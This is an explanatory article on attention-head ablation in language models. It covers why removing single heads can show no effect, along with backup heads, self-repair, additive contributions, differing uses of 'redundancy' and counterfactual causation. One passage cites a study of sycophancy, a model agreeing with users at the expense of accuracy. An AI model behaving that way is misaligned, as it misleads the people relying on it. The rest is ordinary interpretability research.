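# Redundant attention heads and the limits of ablation: why removing a few heads can show no effect late in training

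## What is an attention head ablation, and what is it taken to show?

In an attention head ablation, a researcher switches off one or more of a language model's attention heads, runs the model again and measures what changes. Attention heads are parallel units that copy information from earlier words to the current one. If a behaviour disappears, the heads were evidently involved in it. If nothing changes, researchers usually conclude that they were not. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations.

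Ablation results can be puzzling in fully trained models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small language model, with eight layers of 16 heads each, on short stories mixed with a recall exercise. In the exercise, a sentence gives a secret code word, filler text follows, and the model must supply the word when prompted. After 4,000 training steps, Xu switched off various heads in the first layer.

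| Heads removed from the first layer | Recall accuracy | Prediction error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| Head 3 | 83.1% | 1.71 |
| Heads 0, 1, 5 and 7 | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| Head 15 | 59.6% | 1.73 |
| Heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| All 16 | 12.9% | 3.96 |

Removing head 3 lowers recall by about one percentage point, and removing heads 0, 1, 5 and 7 has no effect. Removing the whole layer ruins recall. These results alone could mean that many heads share the work, that the small ablations missed the heads that matter, or that removing a whole layer breaks the model, whose error on ordinary text more than doubles. Xu narrowed this down by removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15, already singled out because of how their outputs changed during training. Removing those four causes nearly all of the recall loss and does little other harm.

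Yet removing only head 3, which is one of the four, has almost no effect. Xu takes this as redundancy, meaning that several components can each support the behaviour when others are missing. That is plausible, but Xu did not remove the other three while keeping head 3, so it is unclear how much head 3 contributes.

### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and update these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

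At each position, an attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one. These weights sum to one and are called the head's attention pattern. The head transforms the vectors at those positions and outputs their weighted average. One pair of learned matrices determines the weights, and another pair determines the transformation.

The output does not replace the vector at the current position. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the resulting running sum, the residual stream, as a channel that all components share. For a layer with 16 heads the update is:

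new stream = old stream + head 1 + head 2 + … + head 16 + MLP output

All 16 heads read the stream before any of them has added to it, and the MLP reads it after they have. The model computes its logits from the stream that leaves the last layer.

This arrangement makes ablation easy, since each head's output is one term in a sum and an experimenter can change that term alone. It also makes the results harder to interpret. Two heads in a layer can add much the same information, and every later component receives only the total. Changing one head's term can therefore disturb components that have no special connection with that head.

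### Two tasks: induction and indirect object identification

Much of the research on ablation uses two simple behaviours. The first is induction, which means predicting B after a sequence A B … A. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains it by two heads working in series. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies each token's identity into the next position, so the position holding B also contains the information that A came before it. When A occurs again, an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to B's position and raises B's logit. Experimenters usually test this on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases can't help.

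Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. They argued that induction heads drive much of a model's general ability to use earlier text. They considered the causal evidence strong for small attention-only models, but had mainly correlations for large models.

The second task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Anna and Paul came home, Paul handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, does this. Some heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name mover heads copy the other name. The full account includes 26 heads. Some of these are backup heads, which contribute little until an experimenter ablates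 the name movers.

Such a set of components, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit and is proposed as an account of which parts of the network carry out a given behaviour. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) search for the smallest part of the network that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupt everything outside it. Such a search does not need to keep redundant heads, so a head's absence from a published circuit is weak evidence that the head cannot do the job.

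The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and ranks the right name higher in 99.3% of cases. An ablation could shrink the difference from 3.5 to 1 on every sentence without changing any answers, so an experimenter who counted only right answers would record no damage.

### What goes in the head's place

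To ablate a head is to put an uninformative value where its output would have been. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over some set of texts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another, randomly chosen text. The experimenter repeats this with many texts and averages the effects.

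Zero has no special meaning in the network, even though it seems the natural choice. As Wang and colleagues note, later components may have come to rely on a head's average output as a constant background. If so, zeroing the head removes that background and gives them an input unlike any from training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise notes that zeroing a head irrelevant to the task can disrupt later components that are relevant. Its experiments had to keep more components to preserve performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

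Mean and resample ablation leave the model closer to normal operation. They remove what varies across the chosen texts and keep what is constant (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so a head's average output still shows that a name belongs at this point, but not which name.

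Neither method avoids the problem. The average of many outputs may be a vector that no actual text produces. A resampled output is always a real one, which is why *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice. But it may contradict the rest of the network. One head now carries "Alice" while all the others carry "Anna", a combination that may never have occurred in training.

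Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of ablating a head. Deletion is the loss of the information the head was supplying. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the network treat the text as if it were a different one or disrupt later computations. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. Every constant deletes all of the head's information about the text, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. The same argument applies to resampling the head's output from unrelated texts.

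On the IOI task, replacing a component's output with the best constant did far less damage than the usual ablation methods. For the median component, the damage was 11.1% of that from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. Most of the damage from these standard methods therefore did not come from lost information.

Replacing a head's output with the best constant never does more damage than replacing it with zeros or the mean, at least on the measure Li and Janson use. So if zeroing a head does no harm, replacing its output with the best constant would do no harm either, and spoofing cannot explain the lack of effect. Spoofing can explain part of a large effect, which seems most likely when someone zeroes a whole layer at once.

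### Necessary and sufficient

A component or set of components is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it destroys the behaviour in the otherwise intact model. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour, or switch the model's answer, with the rest of the model ablated or held fixed. Barez and colleagues define the necessity score as the fraction of performance lost when the set is ablated. The four heads in Xu's model have a necessity score of 1 − 0.151/0.843, or about 0.82, while head 3 alone scores about 0.01. The sufficiency score is the fraction of performance that remains when only the set is active.

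A component can be necessary for a behaviour or sufficient for it without being both. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show this with a toy circuit in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose a component C works if either A or B delivers the right signal. Breaking only one of them has no effect, so neither is necessary, but when both are broken, restoring either one is enough to restore the behaviour. If C instead needs both signals, breaking either A or B stops it, and when both are broken, restoring only one has no effect.

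The toy circuit also shows that a set of components can be necessary even when no single member is. In the either-or case, the pair is necessary because removing both A and B destroys the behaviour. A researcher who ablates only one component at a time will miss this.

### Checkpoints, and why the same models keep appearing

An ablation measures the effect of removing a head at one point in training. Training changes a model's weights over many thousands of steps, and developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. A researcher can ablate the same head in early and late checkpoints and compare the results. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) does this for Pythia 1B, a model with a billion parameters. Zeroing one group of heads at the checkpoint where the induction circuit formed lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points, but zeroing the same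 heads at the end of training raised it by 0.3 points.

Such comparisons are possible only when the developer publishes intermediate weights, so a few model families dominate this research. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each model, according to Tigges and colleagues. Eleven are from the first 512 steps (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on), and the rest are from every thousandth step up to 143,000, when the model has processed about 300 billion tokens. The closely spaced early checkpoints are valuable because induction heads form after only about two to five billion tokens.

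The other family is OLMo. Tigges and colleagues left it out in 2024 because checkpoints were missing, but later releases have made it usable. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) analyses 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2, from 84 billion to 3,859 billion training tokens. These models are small by current standards, and it is uncertain how far findings about them apply to the largest systems.

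### From "no damage" to "no causal role"

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the standard procedure, which is to remove a head, measure the change in performance, and infer whether the head is necessary for the behaviour. They trace it to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed very little.

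If removing a head does no damage, then the head is not necessary, at least for those inputs, on that measure and at that checkpoint. Concluding that the head plays no causal role requires a further assumption that components are independent, so that removing one has the same effect whether or not another is present. Kadem and Zheng point out that this assumption frequently fails in neural networks. Heads interact through the residual stream, and later components can compensate for a missing one.

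*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) describes this problem in two Pythia models, with 410 million and one billion parameters. At their final checkpoints, both copied repeated text with an accuracy of 0.95, and removing any single head did not change that figure. Removing heads in groups did destroy the ability, so it would be wrong to make the usual inference from the single-head results that no head in either model contributes to copying. In the larger, later models, the smallest group whose removal destroyed the ability had three heads.

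Removing many heads at once can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to credit every removed head with the behaviour that disappears. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing a group of 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1% of the model's induction ability. Removing the same number of heads from the rest of the model destroyed only 2.9%, so the number of heads removed does not explain the loss. Removing a third set, matched to the group layer by layer, destroyed 90.5%. This result is hard to interpret because half of the heads in that set also belonged to the original group, as those layers had too few other heads to build a separate control.

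## How can removing a few heads do nothing when removing many breaks the behaviour?

We can make sense of such results by treating damage as a function of which heads are removed. Let S be a set of heads and D(S) the fall in the chosen performance measure when all the heads in S are removed together, so that D of the empty set is zero. Ablating heads one at a time gives D only for sets with one member. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 144 such sets, but it also has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the single-head values do not determine D for larger sets.

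Three small cases show why. Each has two heads, A and B, and removing both costs the whole behaviour, which counts as 1.

| Heads removed | Parallel: either head suffices | Serial: the behaviour needs both | Additive: each head supplies half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint damage minus the sum of single damages | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The parallel and serial columns match the two versions of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit. Ablating one head at a time reveals serial heads but not parallel ones. Induction seems to start out serial. In the smallest model Dong tested, at a checkpoint just after copying appeared, the previous-token head and the induction head were the only two heads that were individually necessary.

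Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the parallel, serial and additive arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. They studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, sorting connections between components, rather than whole heads, into these three types. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component and measured how far the output moved. Removing one OR connection did little. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR connections into a component nearly always came from components with the same function, as one would expect if those components were interchangeable, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions. All three arrangements therefore seem to occur in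 one small model doing one task.

### Additive heads that look like spares

Whether a head appears to matter also depends on the measure. Suppose six heads each add 1.0 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and the rest of the model subtracts a fixed 3.5. The intact model then has a logit difference of +2.5 and answers correctly.

| Number of heads removed | Logit difference | Damage to the logit difference | Answer |
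|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.5 | 0 | Right |
| 1 | +1.5 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | +0.5 | 2 | Right |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | Wrong |
| 6 | −3.5 | 6 | Wrong |

Each head here contributes 1.0 to the logit difference whatever happens to the others, so the logit difference falls by 1.0 with every head removed. Accuracy stays the same when one or two heads are removed, then collapses at the third. An experimenter who measures only accuracy could naturally but wrongly conclude that the heads compensate for one another.

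With a different opposing push, the same six heads can look serial. If the rest of the model pushes by 5.5, the intact difference is only +0.5. Removing any one head flips the answer, and removing a second costs nothing more in accuracy. (Real test sentences start from different margins, so in practice accuracy would fall more gradually than this.)

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) found something close to the six-head example in models that take both images and text as input. They showed the models pictures of oddly coloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. In a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, removing 21 heads together switched the answer from the remembered colour to the pictured one in 68.4% of cases. For 85.5% of those switches, no single removal was enough to change the answer. Single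 removals still moved the logit difference by 0.2 to 1.7, so these heads were already contributing in the intact model. This fits additive heads well, although it does not rule out some backup among them.

Even a continuous measure can be ambiguous. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), removing nine heads from Pythia 1B lowered the logit of the correct next token by 3.00 on ordinary text, but raised the model's prediction error by only 0.05. The paper takes this as a sign that later components rebuild much of what is missing. A simpler possibility is that every token's logit fell by about three. Because a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, the predictions would then have stayed the same, with nothing to rebuild. The logit difference avoids this ambiguity because a shift common to both answers cancels out.

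### The smallest destroying set

The smallest destroying set is the smallest group of components whose joint ablation destroys the behaviour. In the parallel case, this set is A and B. In the serial case, it is either head alone. In the six-head example, it is any three heads, so there are 20 different smallest sets.

The size of the smallest set of heads whose removal destroys a behaviour is useful to know, but it can be smaller than the number of heads involved. Suppose head A sends a signal to heads B and C, and either of them can use it to produce the behaviour. Removing A alone destroys the behaviour, so the smallest set has one member. Removing B and C together also destroys it, but a researcher who stopped after finding A would not learn that B and C are involved.

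Having to remove more heads to flip the answer doesn't prove that a model has acquired backups. If the push against the six heads weakened from 3.5 to 1.5, flipping the answer would require removing five heads instead of three, even though no head had changed. The same ambiguity applies to Dong's finding that no single head was necessary at the final checkpoints of the two larger models. The number of heads that must be removed could have grown from one to several because the model formed new copies of a head or because the margin widened.

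### Two opposite uses of "redundant"

The last row of the first table gives a measure of how two heads interact:

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

This number is positive when heads act as parallel backups, because the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single damages, and negative when they depend on each other in series. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) extends the subtraction to larger sets. For three heads, subtracting the three single damages and the three pair interactions from the joint damage leaves the part that appears only when all three heads are missing. In the six-head example, every single damage and every pair interaction is zero when measured by accuracy, so testing all the pairs would show no effect.

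Gong and colleagues applied these ideas to the name mover heads of GPT-2 small. On their sentences, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57. Removing the three main name movers lowered it by 0.28, and removing eight known backup heads lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the 0.67 total from removing each head alone. Removing random sets of the same size lowered it by roughly the sum of their heads' individual effects.

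They call the eleven heads a redundant module, so they treat joint damage greater than the sum of the individual damages as a sign of redundancy. The three main name movers alone don't show this, since their joint damage is 0.28, close to the sum of 0.30. An experimenter who removed only the heads already known to matter would have concluded that their effects were additive. Removing all eleven still leaves about half of the logit difference, so even the full set is not a destroying set.

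Other researchers use "redundancy" for the opposite result. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which analyses a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, states that components are redundant when removing them together does less damage than the sum of removing each alone. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated internal features of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Removing two related features together had about 0.74 times the sum of their individual effects, and removing three had about 0.59 times the sum. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as more features are removed.

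Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) use the term the same way in *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They call a pair of heads synergistic when removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, and redundant when it does less.

| Source | Components removed | Joint damage | Sum of single damages | Label |
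|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Three name movers and eight backups | 1.30 | 0.67 | Redundant |
| *Dissecting Jet-Tagger* | Two heads in the first layer | 0.732 | 2.244 | Redundant |
| Jain and colleagues | Heads L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | Redundant |

Part of the confusion probably comes from the difference between adding components and removing them. If two parallel heads are both missing, adding either one restores the whole behaviour and adding both restores no more, so the joint gain is less than the sum of the single gains. If both are present, removing either one has no effect but removing both eliminates the behaviour, so the joint loss is greater than the sum of the single losses. Kendiukhov argues that two features already capture most of the relevant information and a third adds little, which is a claim about adding. In the experiment, which measured removal,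 losing the third feature did little further harm once the first two had gone, whereas with true backups the harm comes from losing the last copy.

Joint damage can also be less than the sum of the individual damages because the measure has reached its floor. If either of two unrelated ablations lowers accuracy from 90% to a chance level of 10%, doing both still lowers it by only 80 points. An experimenter could mistake this floor effect for serial dependence, or, on the reversed usage, for redundancy.

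For the pairs with the lowest values in the table, removing both heads does less damage than removing just one of them, which neither a floor nor a simple chain explains. The damages from removing each of the two jet-tagger heads alone add up to 2.244, so at least one of them must be 1.122 or more, yet removing both does only 0.732 of damage. Removing the other head as well therefore undoes part of the harm, as would happen if the two heads had partly opposite effects downstream. The same is true of L22H3 and L18H5, a pair that Jain and colleagues class as strongly redundant. If each could substitute for the other, removing both should be the most harmful of the three ablations, but it is the least harmful.

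Jain and colleagues measured damage as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after ablation, which for small changes grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If removing either of two heads shifts the logits by the same amount in the same direction, removing both doubles the shift and so quadruples the damage, which is twice the sum of the single damages. If the two shifts point in unrelated directions, the joint damage equals the sum, and if they are opposite it is close to zero. Heads whose effects on the logits simply add can therefore give any ratio of joint damage to summed single damages from 0 to 2. The pairs labelled synergistic had ratios between 1.43 and 1.74, and the pairs labelled redundant had ratios between 0.16 and 0.28, all of which are possible without any backup or dependence between the heads.

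A reported "redundancy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sign of the interaction and the measure used. Below, redundancy means what it did for Xu's four heads. The evidence for it is that removing heads together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, on a measure that has not hit a floor.

### Causes that a counterfactual test misses

Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, which David Lewis set out in 1973. An event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have inherited two weaknesses of this idea that philosophers already knew about.

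Overdetermination occurs when several causes, each sufficient by itself, act at the same time. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit and shatter it. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so the test would count neither throw as a cause. Similarly, two neurons in a network might each be able to drive a third close to its maximum. When both are active, removing either one barely changes the third, so a search that removes one component at a time would discard both.

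In pre-emption, one cause acts first and keeps another from having any effect. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it first, Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Mueller treats backup heads as an example and suggests that ordinary ablation would find the main head and miss the backup. This holds only if the backup compensates incompletely, because otherwise removing the main head would have no effect either. The backup is even harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effect as a head that is irrelevant to the task, so no score based on those quantities can distinguish the two.

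Mueller acknowledges that causes in neural networks usually add up, each with a measurable effect of its own, and that as of 2024 no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. This gives some support to the objection that effects in neural networks are graded, so a partial cause will always leave a partial effect. Mueller replies that researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed a threshold, which turns the graded result into a yes or no.

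*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small network in which one induction head reached about 98% accuracy with all the other induction heads removed. When that head was removed instead, the others together also reached about 98%. Either the single head or the group of others is enough to reach that accuracy, so neither is necessary. However, the weaker heads' contributions within that group appear to add up, so the network combines a parallel arrangement with an additive one.

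### Testing sets and contingencies

The counterfactual approach can handle this well if we consider more than one change at a time. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) compares the simple "but-for" test with a later definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if changing it alone would have prevented the outcome. Halpern's definition allows a set of factors to be the cause if changing the set would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other factors held at their actual values, and if no smaller part of the set would have been enough.

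This handles both rock-throwing stories. When the two rocks strike together, the pair of throws is the cause, because the bottle survives only if both are prevented. In the pre-emption story, the contingency is that Billy's rock doesn't touch the bottle, which is what actually happened. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is the cause.

After removing the three main name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been masking some of what the name movers contributed.

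Even this test misses some causes. In Dyrkolbotn's main example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full lethal dose. Removing Julie's dose saves Bob, but removing Jane's does not. Halpern requires that no smaller part of a cause be enough on its own. Julie's dose is enough, so the pair is not a cause, and Jane does not count as part of one. If Julie's only alternative had been to give half a lethal dose, Jane would count. Dyrkolbotn finds it strange that Jane's status should depend on what Julie might have done, and prefers to ask whether a factor contributed to the outcome.

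The example carries over to ablation quite directly. Suppose one head adds 1.0 to the logit difference, another adds 0.5, and the rest of the model subtracts 0.9. Removing the stronger head flips the answer, while removing the weaker one leaves the model barely correct, at +0.1. The weaker head therefore belongs to no minimal destroying set, even though removing it lowers the logit difference by 0.5. The counterpart to Julie's range of alternatives is the value the experimenter substitutes for a head's output. With a milder replacement, the answer could flip only when both heads are ablated.

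Testing every possible set of components is infeasible in all but very small models. Chen and colleagues point out that a search that removes connections one at a time will usually find only one branch of an OR gate. The first branch tested looks dispensable, so the search discards it, and the remaining branch then becomes necessary. The order of the search determines which branch survives. Chen and colleagues recommend combining removal with the reverse experiment, which starts from a disrupted model and restores components. Restoration finds parallel branches easily but, as in the toy circuit, can miss serial parts. Mueller also recommends using both kinds of intervention.

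### Five explanations for the same result

At least five explanations are possible when removing a few heads does nothing but removing many destroys the behaviour. Several may hold in the same model.

- The model has true backups. The remaining heads can support the behaviour by themselves, and it fails only when the experimenter has removed enough of them. Joint damage should then exceed the sum of the single damages even on a continuous measure such as the logit difference.

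- The heads are additive and the measure has a threshold. Every removal weakens the right answer, but accuracy stays the same until the wrong answer overtakes it. Single removals should leave a clear mark on the logit difference, as they did in the models of Lietzow and colleagues.

- Later components make up for the loss. Since the heads in one layer all read the residual stream together, any reaction must come from further on. It can also vary with the size of the ablation: *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that backup neurons in two models contributed more when both of the main neurons were missing than when only one was.

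- The experimenter removed the wrong heads, and the larger ablation happened to include the right ones. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), removing heads that ranked highly for their match with known gene regulation did nothing to the model's predictions, whereas removing 20 random heads did slight but statistically clear harm. A ranking can also go out of date. By the end of training, the heads that had mattered when induction formed in Pythia 1B no longer did, but removing the heads of the final circuit still cost 3.8 percentage points, as *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports. Even the code can pick out the wrong thing. If it zeroes a slice of the attention output after the model has already mixed the heads together, the slice no longer belongs to any one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations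 Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with correct ablation for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found almost no correlation between the results (r = 0.057).

- The large ablation damages the model in general. Removing a whole layer, or a large share of all the heads, can disrupt later components so badly that many abilities fail together. In GPT-2 large, the group of heads that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* links to induction has 184 of the model's 720 heads. With a quarter of the heads gone, a loss of induction is weak evidence about what those particular heads do unless removing other sets of the same size, from the same layers, does much less harm.

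## Do other components change their output to make up for a removed head?

Removing a head can leave an answer unchanged for two reasons. The other heads may already have been contributing enough to produce the answer, so their output doesn't change. Or a later component may change its output because the head is missing, which offsets part of the loss. Researchers call this second case self-repair, though the term doesn't imply a purpose. We can tell the two cases apart by recording what each remaining component adds to the answer before and after the removal.

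### Direct effect and total effect

An ablation's direct effect is the change in a logit that comes straight from the head's own output, while the experimenter holds every other component at its output from the intact model. Its total effect is the change when all later components recompute from the altered residual stream, as in an ordinary ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two:

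self-repair = total effect − direct effect

Suppose that ablating head A changes the contributions to the right answer's logit as follows.

| Component | Intact model | Head A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +0.5 | 0 |
| Later head B | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Later neuron N | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Logit of the right answer | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The direct effect is −0.5, because head A was adding 0.5 to the right answer's logit. The logit falls by only 0.2, so the total effect is −0.2 and the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = +0.3. Head B supplies 0.2 of this by adding more to the logit than it did before. Neuron N, a single unit in a later MLP, supplies the other 0.1 because it now lowers the logit by less.

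In the earlier example of six additive heads, self-repair is zero because removing each head lowered the logit difference by exactly the amount that head had been adding.

The subtraction measures only net self-repair. If one later component offsets 0.4 of the loss while another malfunctions and adds 0.4 to it, the measured self-repair is zero. The subtraction also suits only heads that affect the logits directly. The previous-token head in an induction circuit affects them almost entirely through a later head, so it has almost no direct effect for other components to repair.

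### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while working out the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They looked for heads that affect the logits directly, rather than through other heads. Three name movers, L9H6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero), L9H9 and L10H0, clearly favoured the right name. Two heads they called negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, worked against it. Wang and colleagues also found backup name movers, which start copying the right name to the output when the name movers are removed.

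The backups' response can hide much of the effect of removing heads. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues described earlier, it offset about two thirds of the effect that removing the three name movers would otherwise have had.

"Backup" describes what a head does on this task and isn't a fixed type of head. Rushing and Nanda found that the same heads sometimes move names in more general text when nothing is ablated.

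*The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, reports similar behaviour in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B. The team removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones about which sport a person plays. They removed a layer by resampling its output at the last position of the prompt, and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

For most prompts and layers, removing an attention layer lowered the logit of the top answer by less than the layer's direct effect, even though any further harm to later layers should have made the drop larger. In the examples the team examined, attention layer 20 contributed more after they removed an earlier attention layer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together made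 up for about 70% of the drop. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot fully explain self-repair.

This result is only limited evidence about removing a layer of heads. The team altered the layer only at the last position, which is much milder than removing it everywhere because its output at all earlier positions stays intact. The compensation also appeared mainly in the middle and later parts of the network. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so removing them did harm mostly through later components. The Hydra effect therefore doesn't explain Xu's results, which came from ablating the first layer.

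### Copy suppression

The negative name movers account for part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, L10H7, on ordinary web text. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" again, and L10H7 lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers kept only this function of the head and mean-ablated the rest, they preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

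On the IOI task, the correct name has already appeared in the prompt, so L10H7 lowers its logit. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction that L10H7 suppresses, so L10H7 then lowers the logit by less. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after this ablation, and found that L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the heads' combined response. Other heads, which had contributed little before, began to raise the correct name's logit. These backup heads used a different mechanism.

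### Taking over and letting go

Suppose head P adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. The direct effect of the ablation is −1.0, the total effect is −0.3, and the self-repair is 0.7. This repair could come from a later component taking over P's work or from one that just stops subtracting from the logit, and the difference matters a great deal.

| | Intact model | P ablated |
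|---|---|---|
| Letting go: a later component subtracts 70% of what P adds | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Taking over: a later component adds 0.7 only when P is missing | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |

If the later component was subtracting, P's net effect on the answer was only 0.3, and the ablation measured this correctly. If the later component instead takes over when P is removed, P was supplying the whole 1.0 in the intact model, and the small drop badly understates its role. Only the second case involves redundancy, because another component can support the behaviour without P. The self-repair figure is 0.7 in both cases, so we have to look at the individual components to tell which has happened.

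*The Hydra Effect* draws the same distinction with toy equations, calling the first erasure and the second self-repair. Both appear in its measurements on Chinchilla 7B. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when the team removed earlier layers. When the team removed layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLPs that had been lowering the top answer, so much of the apparent repair at that depth was those MLPs lowering it less.

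### Self-repair in ordinary text

IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda studied whether models compensate for the loss of a single head in general text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families with up to seven billion parameters. For Pythia and GPT-2, they used a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. They ablated one head at a time by resampling and measured the logit of the correct next token. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

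In every model family, many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still did some damage on average. The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Later changes might offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, where removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Some heads in Pythia 410M had large direct effects that showed no clear relation to the damage from removing them. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that similar noise in Chinchilla 7B came from removing whole layers at once, but the noise persisted when they removed single heads.

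They still think ablation can reveal the most important heads. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they would still rank highest even if their measured effects shrank by a large fraction. Heads near the cut-off are easier to misclassify, because uneven repair could move them to either side of it.

They also informally observed that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired. If this is right, self-repair is a poor explanation for why no single head was necessary for copying in two fully trained Pythia models, and parallel or additive heads are a more likely one.

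### Rescaling by LayerNorm

Some self-repair comes from the final LayerNorm rather than from another head or MLP. Just before the model computes the logits, this LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If removing a head makes the stream shorter, the divisor shrinks, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

Pythia models make this easy to isolate. Their attention heads and MLPs read the residual stream in parallel, so after a head in the last layer only the final LayerNorm remains. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for these heads. With S as the divisor in the intact model and S′ as the divisor after the ablation, they derive:

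change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect of removing the head is −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the expected loss of 0.5.

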